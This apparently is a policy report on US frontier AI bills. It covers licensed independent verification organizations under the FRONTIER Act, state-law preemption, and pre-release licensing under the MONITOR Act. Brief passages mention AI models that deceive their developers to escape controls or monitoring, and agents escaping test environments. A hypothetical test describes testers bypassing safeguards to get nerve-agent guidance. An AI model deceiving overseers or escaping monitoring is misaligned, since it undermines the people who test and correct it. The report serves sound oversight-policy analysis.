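If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have 180 days, until August 28, to issue the rules for licensing IVOs. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first license. The bill sets no deadline for granting that license, so the date of the first assessment depends on how long the Under Secretary takes to grant it. The table uses the time limits in the House text and assumes that everyone takes as long as the bill allows and that an IVO's first six months start when the developer hires it.

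| Step | If the first license comes immediately | If the first license takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| Bill becomes law | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
| Licensing rules due | August 28, 2027 | August 28, 2027 |
| First IVO gets a license | August 28, 2027 | February 28, 2028 |
| Developers must have hired an IVO | August 28, 2028 | February 28, 2029 |
| First assessment report due | February 28, 2029 | August 28, 2029 |

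The first column is unrealistic, since the Under Secretary could hardly review an application on the day the rules came out. Two and a half years from enactment to the first report is more plausible. A developer that released a major model every three months would release ten in that time. ARI expects that setting up the market will take years, and objects that the bill would override state laws in the meantime.

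A shortage of IVOs could also cause delay. The one-year clock would start for all very large developers as soon as one IVO with room for a client had a license. If five developers needed an IVO and that one could handle only two clients, the other three would depend on more IVOs being licensed within the year. The bill authorizes no general funding for the new office that would issue the licenses, although it allows fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

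Compliance audits would start sooner. Large developers would have to hire an auditor by March 1, 2028, which is also the deadline for publishing a framework that meets the new requirements. The first auditors might therefore have very little compliance to check. Emergency orders would be available from the day the bill became law.

The simplest way to speed up assessments would be to give the Under Secretary a deadline for issuing the first licenses, and perhaps to allow provisional licenses for groups that already test frontier models. Provisional licensing would mean accepting methods that are still developing, but so would full licensing.

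### The standard: benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for assessments. The bill does not specify how to measure the benefits or the risk.

Suppose Larkfield's new model will bring the public $30 billion in benefits, and one IVO estimates a 1% chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the model passes. A second IVO puts the chance at 5%, which raises the expected loss to $50 billion, so the model fails. No existing test can reliably tell a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 5% chance, so the result would depend heavily on which IVO Larkfield had hired.

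The standard also compares totals, when it would often make more sense to ask what one more precaution would achieve. Suppose Larkfield could cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% by spending another month on safeguards, at a cost of $1 billion. That would avoid $5 billion in expected losses, but Larkfield's model already passes without the extra work. The duty of "reasonable care" in California's vetoed SB 1047 would probably have handled this case better, because courts applying that kind of duty can weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

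ARI objects that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies that have a strong incentive to release risky models. This is only partly true for the largest developers, because an IVO would judge the same question, though perhaps after release. No IVO would do so for developers in the middle tier.

Companies' own definitions of acceptable risk give some reason for concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every developer examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The bill's phrase, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," is hardly better, although the bill defines it.

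In other dangerous industries, government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable. CFG, a European think tank, found this pattern in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Hadfield and Clark also assign such value judgments to democratic governments and leave only the methods to private regulators. They accept that a government may state an outcome as a principle instead of a number. But if the principle is too vague, private IVOs end up deciding how much danger the public should accept.

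Supporters of the bill have two good replies. Any workable standard has to count a model's benefits, because a rule against all catastrophic risk might block a model that would save many lives by speeding up vaccine research. King also argues that technical standards in a statute would soon be out of date. Fathom likewise praises the bill for setting a single public standard without writing any testing method into law.

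Neither reply rules out including numbers in a regulation. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could specify how IVOs should estimate probabilities, or a level of risk above which they should recommend further precautions. The estimates would still be rough, but IVOs would at least use the same method.

### Near-immunity from lawsuits

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from the IVO's willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Roughly, the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, without justification, and despite an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. The plaintiff would have to prove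 this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

Carelessness would not be enough for the exception to apply. If an IVO barely looked at Larkfield's new model, copied its previous conclusions and missed a glaring danger, the families of people who died could probably not recover anything from it. The exception doesn't cover property damage, so a power company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied in its report.

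The argument for immunity is that few organizations could do this work without it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes property damage above $1 billion. For an IVO that takes in $20 million a year, a $1 billion judgment would equal 50 years of revenue, and insurance against such a claim might be unaffordable or unavailable. The small nonprofits that do much of the best testing today would be at the greatest risk. An IVO worried about lawsuits might also write vague reports so that they couldn't be used against it in court.

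These arguments support limiting liability more than almost abolishing it. Congress could cap damages at, say, five times the IVO's annual fee from the developer, and remove the cap for reckless work or deliberate lies. An IVO that earned $20 million from Larkfield would then risk up to $100 million for ordinary carelessness. It might be able to insure against that, and an insurer would have its own reasons to check the IVO's methods.

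Even with immunity, IVOs could lose their licenses, and lying to a federal agency can be a crime. Victims could still sue the developer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the June draft already contained a liability shield for IVOs, so the July bill kept this part of the design.

The liability shield does not cover ordinary compliance auditors. They would only check whether a company kept its own promises, yet they could face more lawsuits than the IVOs, which would judge whether those promises were enough.

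### Payment by the company under assessment

The developer would choose and pay its IVO. The bill itself bans compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, but it leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, who would have to make IVOs disclose their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff. Even under strict rules, only a handful of AI companies would be required to hire an IVO, and losing one of them as a customer could ruin it.

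King expects competition to keep IVOs honest and efficient, because no developer would want a slow, incompetent or expensive one. But developers might also avoid strict IVOs, so an IVO would have to fear losing its license more than losing a client.

Financial auditing has struggled with this problem for decades. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had chosen and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk. According to the Cato Institute, Andersen collapsed after it was convicted of destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. In 2002 Congress created a board to regulate the auditors of public companies.

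The board can inspect and punish auditors, and Congress restricted the other services they may sell to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress did not adopt a proposal, supported by three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to require companies to change auditors regularly. The FRONTIER Act follows much the same approach, with the Under Secretary in the board's role.

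Credit ratings show the same weakness. A company usually pays an agency to rate its debt. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Clark and Hadfield discussed the credit-rating agencies' role in the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings for their own proposal. They also found more hopeful examples, including private certifiers of medical devices.

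### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

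On paper, this system had some stronger safeguards than the FRONTIER Act. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some plants could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

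The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers randomly put half of them under new rules and left the other half under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant. The fee covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
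- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

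The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. This matters for AI because assessments are meant to make developers safer, and more accurate reports would be much less useful if developers changed nothing in response.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show the effect of random assignment or central payment alone. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

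Auditing plants in Gujarat differs from auditing AI in two important ways. First, a second inspector can measure the same chimney a week or two later and get a fairly comparable number, but nobody can measure the true chance of a catastrophe that way. Second, Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while the top tier of the FRONTIER Act might have five companies. An IVO could not spread its risk across many clients, and a developer would soon get to know every IVO in the market.

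Some parts of the Gujarat system would still transfer. A second team could rerun a sample of an IVO's model evaluations, check that the IVO had read the documents it cited, and interview some of the same staff. The July bill would let the Under Secretary order such checks, since it allows extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but it does not require any. Repeating 20% of the assessments, chosen at random and without warning, seems affordable, because five developers with two reports each per year would mean two repeats a year.

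Central payment would require amending the Act. Developers could pay a fee to the Commerce Department, which would pay the IVOs at a fixed rate. The department could also assign IVOs to developers, as the state would assign evaluators under California's new AB 1. Developers could reasonably object that an assigned IVO might lack the right expertise or know too much about a rival's secrets. The department could give each developer a list of three qualified IVOs, let it strike one name, and choose at random between the other two.

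## The dispute over overriding state law: the Great American AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose some of their power to regulate AI developers in exchange for the Act's audits and assessments. Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. Some Republicans tried to use it in 2025 without offering much federal regulation in return. Their proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, later reduced to five. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

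Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported that moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a version of it, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks. On June 4, 2026, the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption of state law with mandatory outside audits.

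### The bargain in the June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment, and again every six months. The IVO would have checked whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether its precautions were good enough. The July bill later reserved the second check for the largest developers. CAISI, the government's testing center, would have written the rules for IVOs.

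In return, no state could have enforced a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The audits, disclosure rules and bar on state laws would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them.

However, the draft would have barred state laws a year before developers had to meet its own requirements. If Congress had enacted it on September 1, 2026, the bar would have begun that day, but developers would have had until September 1, 2027 to publish a federal safety framework and hire an IVO. Both the bar and the requirements would have ended on September 1, 2029, after three years of preemption and about two years of audits. During the first year, California could not have enforced its own rule that developers publish a framework and follow it, and no federal rule would have replaced it.

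Even the one-year deadline for audits looks hard to meet. The Commerce Department would have had 60 days to establish the center in its new form and another three months to appoint a director. That would have left about seven months to write licensing rules, take public comments, and license enough IVOs for every large developer.

Another clause might have weakened the audits by accident. It would have barred any government from regulating a company using information the company gave the center under the center's listed duties, which included receiving audit results. A court would probably still have let prosecutors use the audit reports, because the draft elsewhere told IVOs to refer dangerous violations to them, but a developer's lawyers could have argued otherwise.

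### Which state laws would have fallen?

The draft defined "development" as everything a developer does to a model before deployment. This included choosing training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. It made three exceptions:

- laws of general applicability, such as ordinary fraud laws, along with lawsuits under state common law
- laws on what happens when a company deploys a model or afterward, including how it offers AI products to the public
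- powers that the draft itself gave to states, such as letting state attorneys general sue developers that broke the federal rules.

The main targets were the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the bar on state laws covered the development of any AI model, while the federal duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state rule on developing smaller models would therefore have been overridden with no federal rule to replace it.

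Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, lists several other laws that the draft would almost certainly have overridden. They include a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and parts of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. He is less sure about laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's. These laws apply to companies that operate chatbots, but a company might have to change how it trains the model in order to comply.

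The uncertainty comes from the words "specifically regulating," which Bullock says no existing preemption law uses. Suppose a state banned offering its residents a frontier model that no outsider had tested. On its face, the ban regulates offering a product, which the draft left to the states. But a developer could comply only by arranging a test before release, and testing at that stage counts as development.

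Bullock expects courts to look at the practical effect. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the court held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. Bullock concedes that the federal meat law was worded more broadly than the draft. The draft's explicit exception for offering AI products would also have given states a reasonable counterargument. Lawsuits over which state laws survived would probably have lasted years, possibly longer than the three-year bar.

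### Best federal framework, net-negative as written

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that it would still do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

Bullock praises the draft mainly for the power it gives to write detailed rules. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but its law doesn't explicitly let any agency decide what those standards are for frontier AI. He expects that without such standards, auditors will compete for clients by being lenient. Under the draft, CAISI could have set conflict-of-interest rules and withdrawn licenses, and the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock says California has no practical way to set such a minimum, so xAI complies with the state's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions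 only cursorily.

He also thinks the federal government needs practice, because only it will have the resources and legal authority to respond if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, and an agency can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. State laws can't give it that practice, even if their text is nearly identical to the federal rules.

Bullock weighs these benefits against the breadth of the preemption clause, and especially the future laws it would have blocked. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois meant their laws as a starting point for later ones. Bullock expects that as models become more capable, states will pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do, so he fears the draft's framework would have stayed in place indefinitely after it became inadequate.

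The three-year expiry date partly addresses that worry, since power would have returned to the states if Congress did nothing. But Congress could have renewed the bar on state laws and let the audits lapse. The draft's rulemaking power would also have mattered only if officials wanted to use it, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If his department had written weak rules, states could not have made up for them.

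Bullock would have accepted replacing state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports with federal ones, so his objection was to a clause that the sponsors could rewrite.

### How Democrats, safety groups and industry responded

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release and that labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. The headline overstates the clause, which would have left general consumer protection laws in place. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Bullock thought this was unfair because hardly any other federal bill was as ambitious. Stronger bills appeared by December, which makes the commission's criticism look fairer in hindsight, though Congress has not passed those either.

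Safety groups were divided. The Washington Examiner said they favored the draft, while Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Groups that mainly wanted federal audits quickly had more reason to like the draft than those that expected more from the states.

Some in the industry also objected to the draft, despite its preemption of state law. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could endanger trade secrets. The draft offered some protection by exempting audit reports from public records requests and letting developers set narrow security rules for IVOs. But any state attorney general could have signed up to receive the reports, so dozens of offices might have held sensitive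 details about the weaknesses of frontier models, and some would probably have guarded them badly.

### The narrower clause in the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the preemption clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the new clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The clause would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for the companies and people who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own use and purchase of AI.

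This was close to the exchange Bullock had asked for. The table compares the two clauses. The June column draws on his analysis and the draft's text, and the July column applies the summary's wording.

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mostly overridden | Main targets of the clause |
| Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly overridden | Kept |
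| Idaho's chatbot safety law | Unclear | Probably kept |
| A future limit on computing power for frontier research | Overridden | Possibly kept |
| Ordinary fraud laws | Kept | Kept |

On its own, the word "new" suggests that existing state laws would survive and that states couldn't add to them. But the summary also says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, which governors had signed before the sponsors introduced the bill. A company and a state attorney general could easily disagree about whether the Illinois audits were still compulsory.

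Sorting state laws by subject would also block some mild state laws while possibly allowing stricter ones. A state could not require a developer to publish more about its safety tests, but it might be able to ban the release of a dangerous model, since a release ban is not obviously disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. A court could still strike down the ban if it found that the ban conflicted with the federal system in some other way.

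ARI, the safety campaign group, called the July bill an improvement on the draft but criticized it for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### One national standard or a patchwork?

The bill's supporters want developers to follow one set of rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, and quotes Obernolte's promise of "clear rules of the road" for developers. The June draft went further, declaring AI development a matter of national economic significance that required uniform federal oversight.

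So far, the three state laws differ little. Where their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the shortest. Only Illinois requires an audit, so no developer yet faces conflicting audit requirements.

That could soon change if California passes its new AB 1, because the state would assign an evaluator to a developer that had already hired a different auditor for Illinois. If ten states eventually required their own yearly audits, at a hypothetical $5 million each, the $50 million total would be 10% of revenue for a company taking in $500 million a year and 0.5% for one taking in $10 billion. For the biggest developers, security might matter more than the expense, because every additional audit team with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them.

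Congress could solve much of this problem without taking power from the states. If other states copied the Illinois rule that lets officials accept equivalent federal audits, one thorough federal audit could satisfy all of them, and a state that wanted an extra check could require only that check. Developers would still face different state laws, such as a ban on release in one state, so this would not satisfy a company that wants complete uniformity.

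The main argument against preemption is that a weak federal rule could replace a stronger state one. The June draft would have done this in several places, as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows:

- It copied California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and would have displaced the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.
- Its definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws include.
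- It protected whistleblowers from retaliation but, unlike California and Illinois, did not require companies to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

The draft did go further than the state laws in some ways. It would have counted some incidents that the state laws exclude because no harm resulted, and only the draft would have licensed auditors. The July bill adopted the 72-hour deadline and added deception to its definition, so objections to the draft did improve the federal rules.

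But the July bill still had gaps that a state law would fill. The bank from the previous section, for example, has huge revenue but trains only one frontier model. Illinois would require it to have a yearly audit because of its revenue. If the July bill overrode the Illinois law, the bank would no longer need any outside check, because it spends too little on AI for the bill to require one.

States have also acted sooner than Congress, although only one of their three laws requires audits. But much of the federal disclosure section is copied from California's, which suggests that state laws are useful trials even for people who prefer a national rule.

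In their September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy groups asked Congress to set a strong federal floor that states could build on, and not to remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards." The groups ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a research group popular with social conservatives. A floor would let states add to weak federal rules, but developers would still have to follow whatever different rules the states set.

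### What Trahan changed in the autumn

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, and promised the full text later, according to the Targeted News Service. Obernolte, the lead sponsor of the July bill, has not formally signed on to the new version.

The biggest change is to preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised act would not override stronger state laws. Illinois could keep its audits, and California could pass AB 1. The bank in the example above would still have its yearly audit.

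A new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. But the July bill did not clearly require companies to carry out an IVO's corrections, and the power to block a model is a clumsy substitute for that requirement. An official who wanted a company to improve its defenses against theft would have to threaten to block the whole model, and might hesitate to do so over a weakness that was serious but not yet an emergency.

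Bullock found the same gap in the June draft and asked for a clear legal power to make developers act on an auditor's findings. He wrote that Trahan's office had signaled it might add that power, along with better protection for whistleblowers. Those additions would do more to make the assessments effective than further changes to the preemption clause.

Even after the revision, the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three leading proposals in Congress, and Hashim and colleagues say it sets no binding safety standards. That makes the change to preemption more important, because a state that considers the federal evaluations too lenient could add its own standards, which it could not safely have done under the June draft.

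### Why preemption dropped out of the leading bills

The other two leading proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would not override stronger state laws either. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Six months earlier, preemption had been half of the most serious bipartisan proposal, and the White House had spent months trying to override state AI safety laws.

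Part of the explanation is who wrote the bills. Obernolte wanted preemption, and Trahan accepted it to get a Republican partner for compulsory audits. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act without a Republican partner, and Trahan revised her act without Obernolte's name on it, so neither had to offer preemption to a cosponsor. The SAFE AI Act does have a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, so at least one Republican was willing to support strong federal rules without preemption.

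The summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of whistleblowers, both cited in the advocacy groups' letter, also weakened the argument for trusting a light federal rule. State laws had become harder to attack because Illinois had passed its audit law almost unanimously. A member of Congress who voted to override that law would have had to explain why the public needed less protection than Illinois legislators of both parties had approved.

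A final law could still include preemption. The three proposals show what their mostly Democratic authors want, but they would probably need Republican votes to pass a bill in the Senate, and preemption is the concession they could most easily offer. If it returns, the July clause would be a better starting point than the June one, provided that Congress specifies which existing state laws would survive and delays the override until federal audits have begun.

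## The MONITOR Act: federal approval before a model is released

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The bill would require a developer to get the federal government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model before its outside assessment.

Schiff (2026) had set out his reasons three months earlier in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He argued that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and on foreign interference online, and had failed both times. He thought one of the most promising ideas for AI was to put "truly independent monitors" inside the companies, and he wanted a law requiring every developer to accept them.

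### What the bill would require

Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a "full-on licensing regime." A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run it, and IVOs, the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act, would evaluate the models. IVOs would therefore matter more than under the FRONTIER Act. A slow evaluation might leave the developer with nothing to sell in the meantime, and if an IVO missed a danger, the regulator might approve the model based on the IVO's report.

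The MONITOR Act would require a license for each model, whereas the 2023 framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office would have licensed companies. Licensing companies takes less work, because a company in good standing can release several models without a separate decision on each. But a careful company can still produce a dangerous model, and only a license for each model would require someone to examine it.

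Hashim and colleagues describe the bill's structure but omit several details that would determine how strict it is. Other federal proposals show the range of options for those details.

| Detail | How another federal proposal handles it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count as advanced | FRONTIER Act: more than 10^26 training operations | A computation threshold misses smaller models with dangerous skills |
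| What a developer must submit | Hawley–Blumenthal bill: code, training data and weights on request | Testers can't check what they can't see |
| Time limit for a decision | June executive order: up to 30 days of voluntary access | Without a limit, a slow regulator could hold back safe models |
| Standard for refusing approval | FRONTIER Act's test for assessments: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | When tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the case |
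| Appeal | September Senate draft: a challenge in federal court | A refusal that nobody can review invites abuse |
| Internal use | SAFE AI Act: tests before internal deployment | A model can do damage before its release |

### One model's path to release

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company with the 20-question safety framework, finishes training a model on March 1. The steps below follow the bill's basic structure, but the dates, the 60-day limit and the regulator's options are assumptions.

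1. On March 8 Larkfield applies for approval. It submits its own test results and a description of its safeguards, and gives an IVO a version of the model with the safeguards removed.
2. On April 5 the IVO reports that this version can guide an amateur through most of the work of making a nerve agent. The safeguards usually prevent this, but testers got around them in 2 of 40 attempts.
3. On April 12 the regulator tells Larkfield that it will not approve the model without a second filter and another round of tests.
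4. On April 26 the IVO reports that all 40 new attempts failed.
5. On May 3 the regulator approves the model, 56 days after the application.

Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made Larkfield wait for that approval.

The fourth step provides limited reassurance. Even if attackers could succeed 7% of the time, 40 attempts would all fail about one time in 20. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the IVO would need about 300 failed attempts in a row. The regulator would have to decide how much testing is enough, because a standard such as "acceptable risk" does not specify an amount.

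Developers often modify a model after release, and a 56-day review of every change would be unworkable. But if no change needed approval, Larkfield could remove the second filter in June. Aviation rules distinguish minor changes to an approved design from major ones. A sensible rule for AI models might require a new review only when a developer weakens safeguards or makes the model substantially more capable.

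### The bipartisan draft of September 2026

Schiff was not the first senator in 2026 to want the government to be able to stop a release. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the terms that Reuters had obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would have given developers of the most capable models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could have challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden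 state AI laws.

This power to block a model was weaker than a licensing requirement because the developer could go ahead unless the government acted. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models, whereas Cruz later said he wanted a role for "independent judges." Under the MONITOR Act, private organizations would examine the model and the government would decide whether to approve its release.

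The September bill did not appear on schedule. Cruz had canceled a Commerce Committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and said only that he might hold one in September. On September 15, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that there was also no timetable for votes on AI bills from Kennedy, Hawley and Bernie Sanders. Thune was still working on his bill in early October, and Hashim and colleagues did not include it in their December 4 count of three serious frontier AI bills.

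### Cantwell's principles

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of Thune's negotiations and published her own plan on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under her plan, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open ones. The government and outside groups would then test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards.

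A committee aide suggested dividing the tests by expertise. Government specialists could test whether a model helps design biological or nuclear weapons, and private testers could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This makes more sense than giving every test to one body, because private testers often lack access to classified weapons knowledge, and the government has no similar advantage in studying deception.

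Continuous testing would partly solve the problem of updates, since testers would keep working after the model went on sale. But the principles did not specify what would happen to a model that failed. The aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal and that later negotiations would settle enforcement. Still, the plan went much further than a bill Cantwell had co-sponsored earlier in the year with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. That bill directed the government's AI testing center to develop voluntary standards.

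Cantwell's plan was not a bill, but her staff expected it might become several. Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They will take over in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and Cantwell could then return as chair of the Commerce Committee. The MONITOR Act, like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, will almost certainly lapse before then, and Schiff would have to reintroduce it. Even with a Democratic majority, a licensing law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

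### A test that can stop a release

Supporters of licensing argue first that the alternatives are weak. A developer that has spent $1 billion training a model has a strong reason to release it, and may do so despite a critical report. If a bad result can stop the release, the developer has a reason to fix the problem and to start testing early, because every week of waiting costs it sales.

A power to block models would provide some of that pressure, and all three leading proposals include one. But a license requirement also holds back models that the government hasn't had time to test. If developers finish 20 advanced models in a year and testers can examine only 12, the other eight have to wait under a license, whereas they can reach customers untested if the government has only a power to block.

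A deadline could remove that advantage. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would require the government's testing center to evaluate models before release. The center could not block them, however, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Khan points out that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the center has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A licensing law that approved models automatically after 60 days would have the same weakness. Without a deadline, a shortage of testers would delay safe models, so either kind of law needs enough money for testing.

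Licensing also shifts the burden of proof, because the developer normally has to show that its model meets the standard. Gillian Hadfield explained in the Washington Examiner that under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, a verifier that found a product too dangerous could alert an attorney general, who could go to court. The government would then have had to make the case against the model. The Commerce Department would likewise have to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, and the Foundation for American Innovation counts the department's limited role as a strength of that bill. Because current tests often give unclear answers, the burden of proof could decide many cases.

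### How far does the comparison with drugs and aircraft go?

Supporters of licensing can point out that the government already approves new drugs and aircraft before anyone sells them. For drugs, Congress tried a weaker version first. After a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress passed a law the next year that required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

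In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period after which approval was automatic. She kept the drug off the American market, but a less stubborn reviewer might have let the period run out. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked.

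The comparison is weaker on evidence. A trial with several thousand patients can show whether a heart drug prevents heart attacks, because heart attacks are common enough to count. AI catastrophes are too rare to count, so testers measure what a model can do and then estimate what people might do with it, which leaves much more room for error.

To illustrate what those errors could cost, suppose 1 in 50 models is dangerous, and the tests catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. For every 50 models, the regulator would on average stop 0.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, so about six out of seven refusals would be mistakes. Licensing could still be worthwhile. If each mistaken refusal cost $2 billion and each dangerous release caused an average of $50 billion in harm, licensing would prevent $40 billion in harm at a cost of about $10 billion. It would cost more than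 it saved if the average harm per dangerous release were below roughly $12 billion.

Aircraft are a closer match, because serious failures are rare and engineers have to work out in advance how a system might fail. But the Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and investigators found that key officials at the agency had not fully understood the plane's flight-control software. IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but a regulator relying on IVO reports would still need enough expertise to notice what was missing.

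### Protection for incumbents

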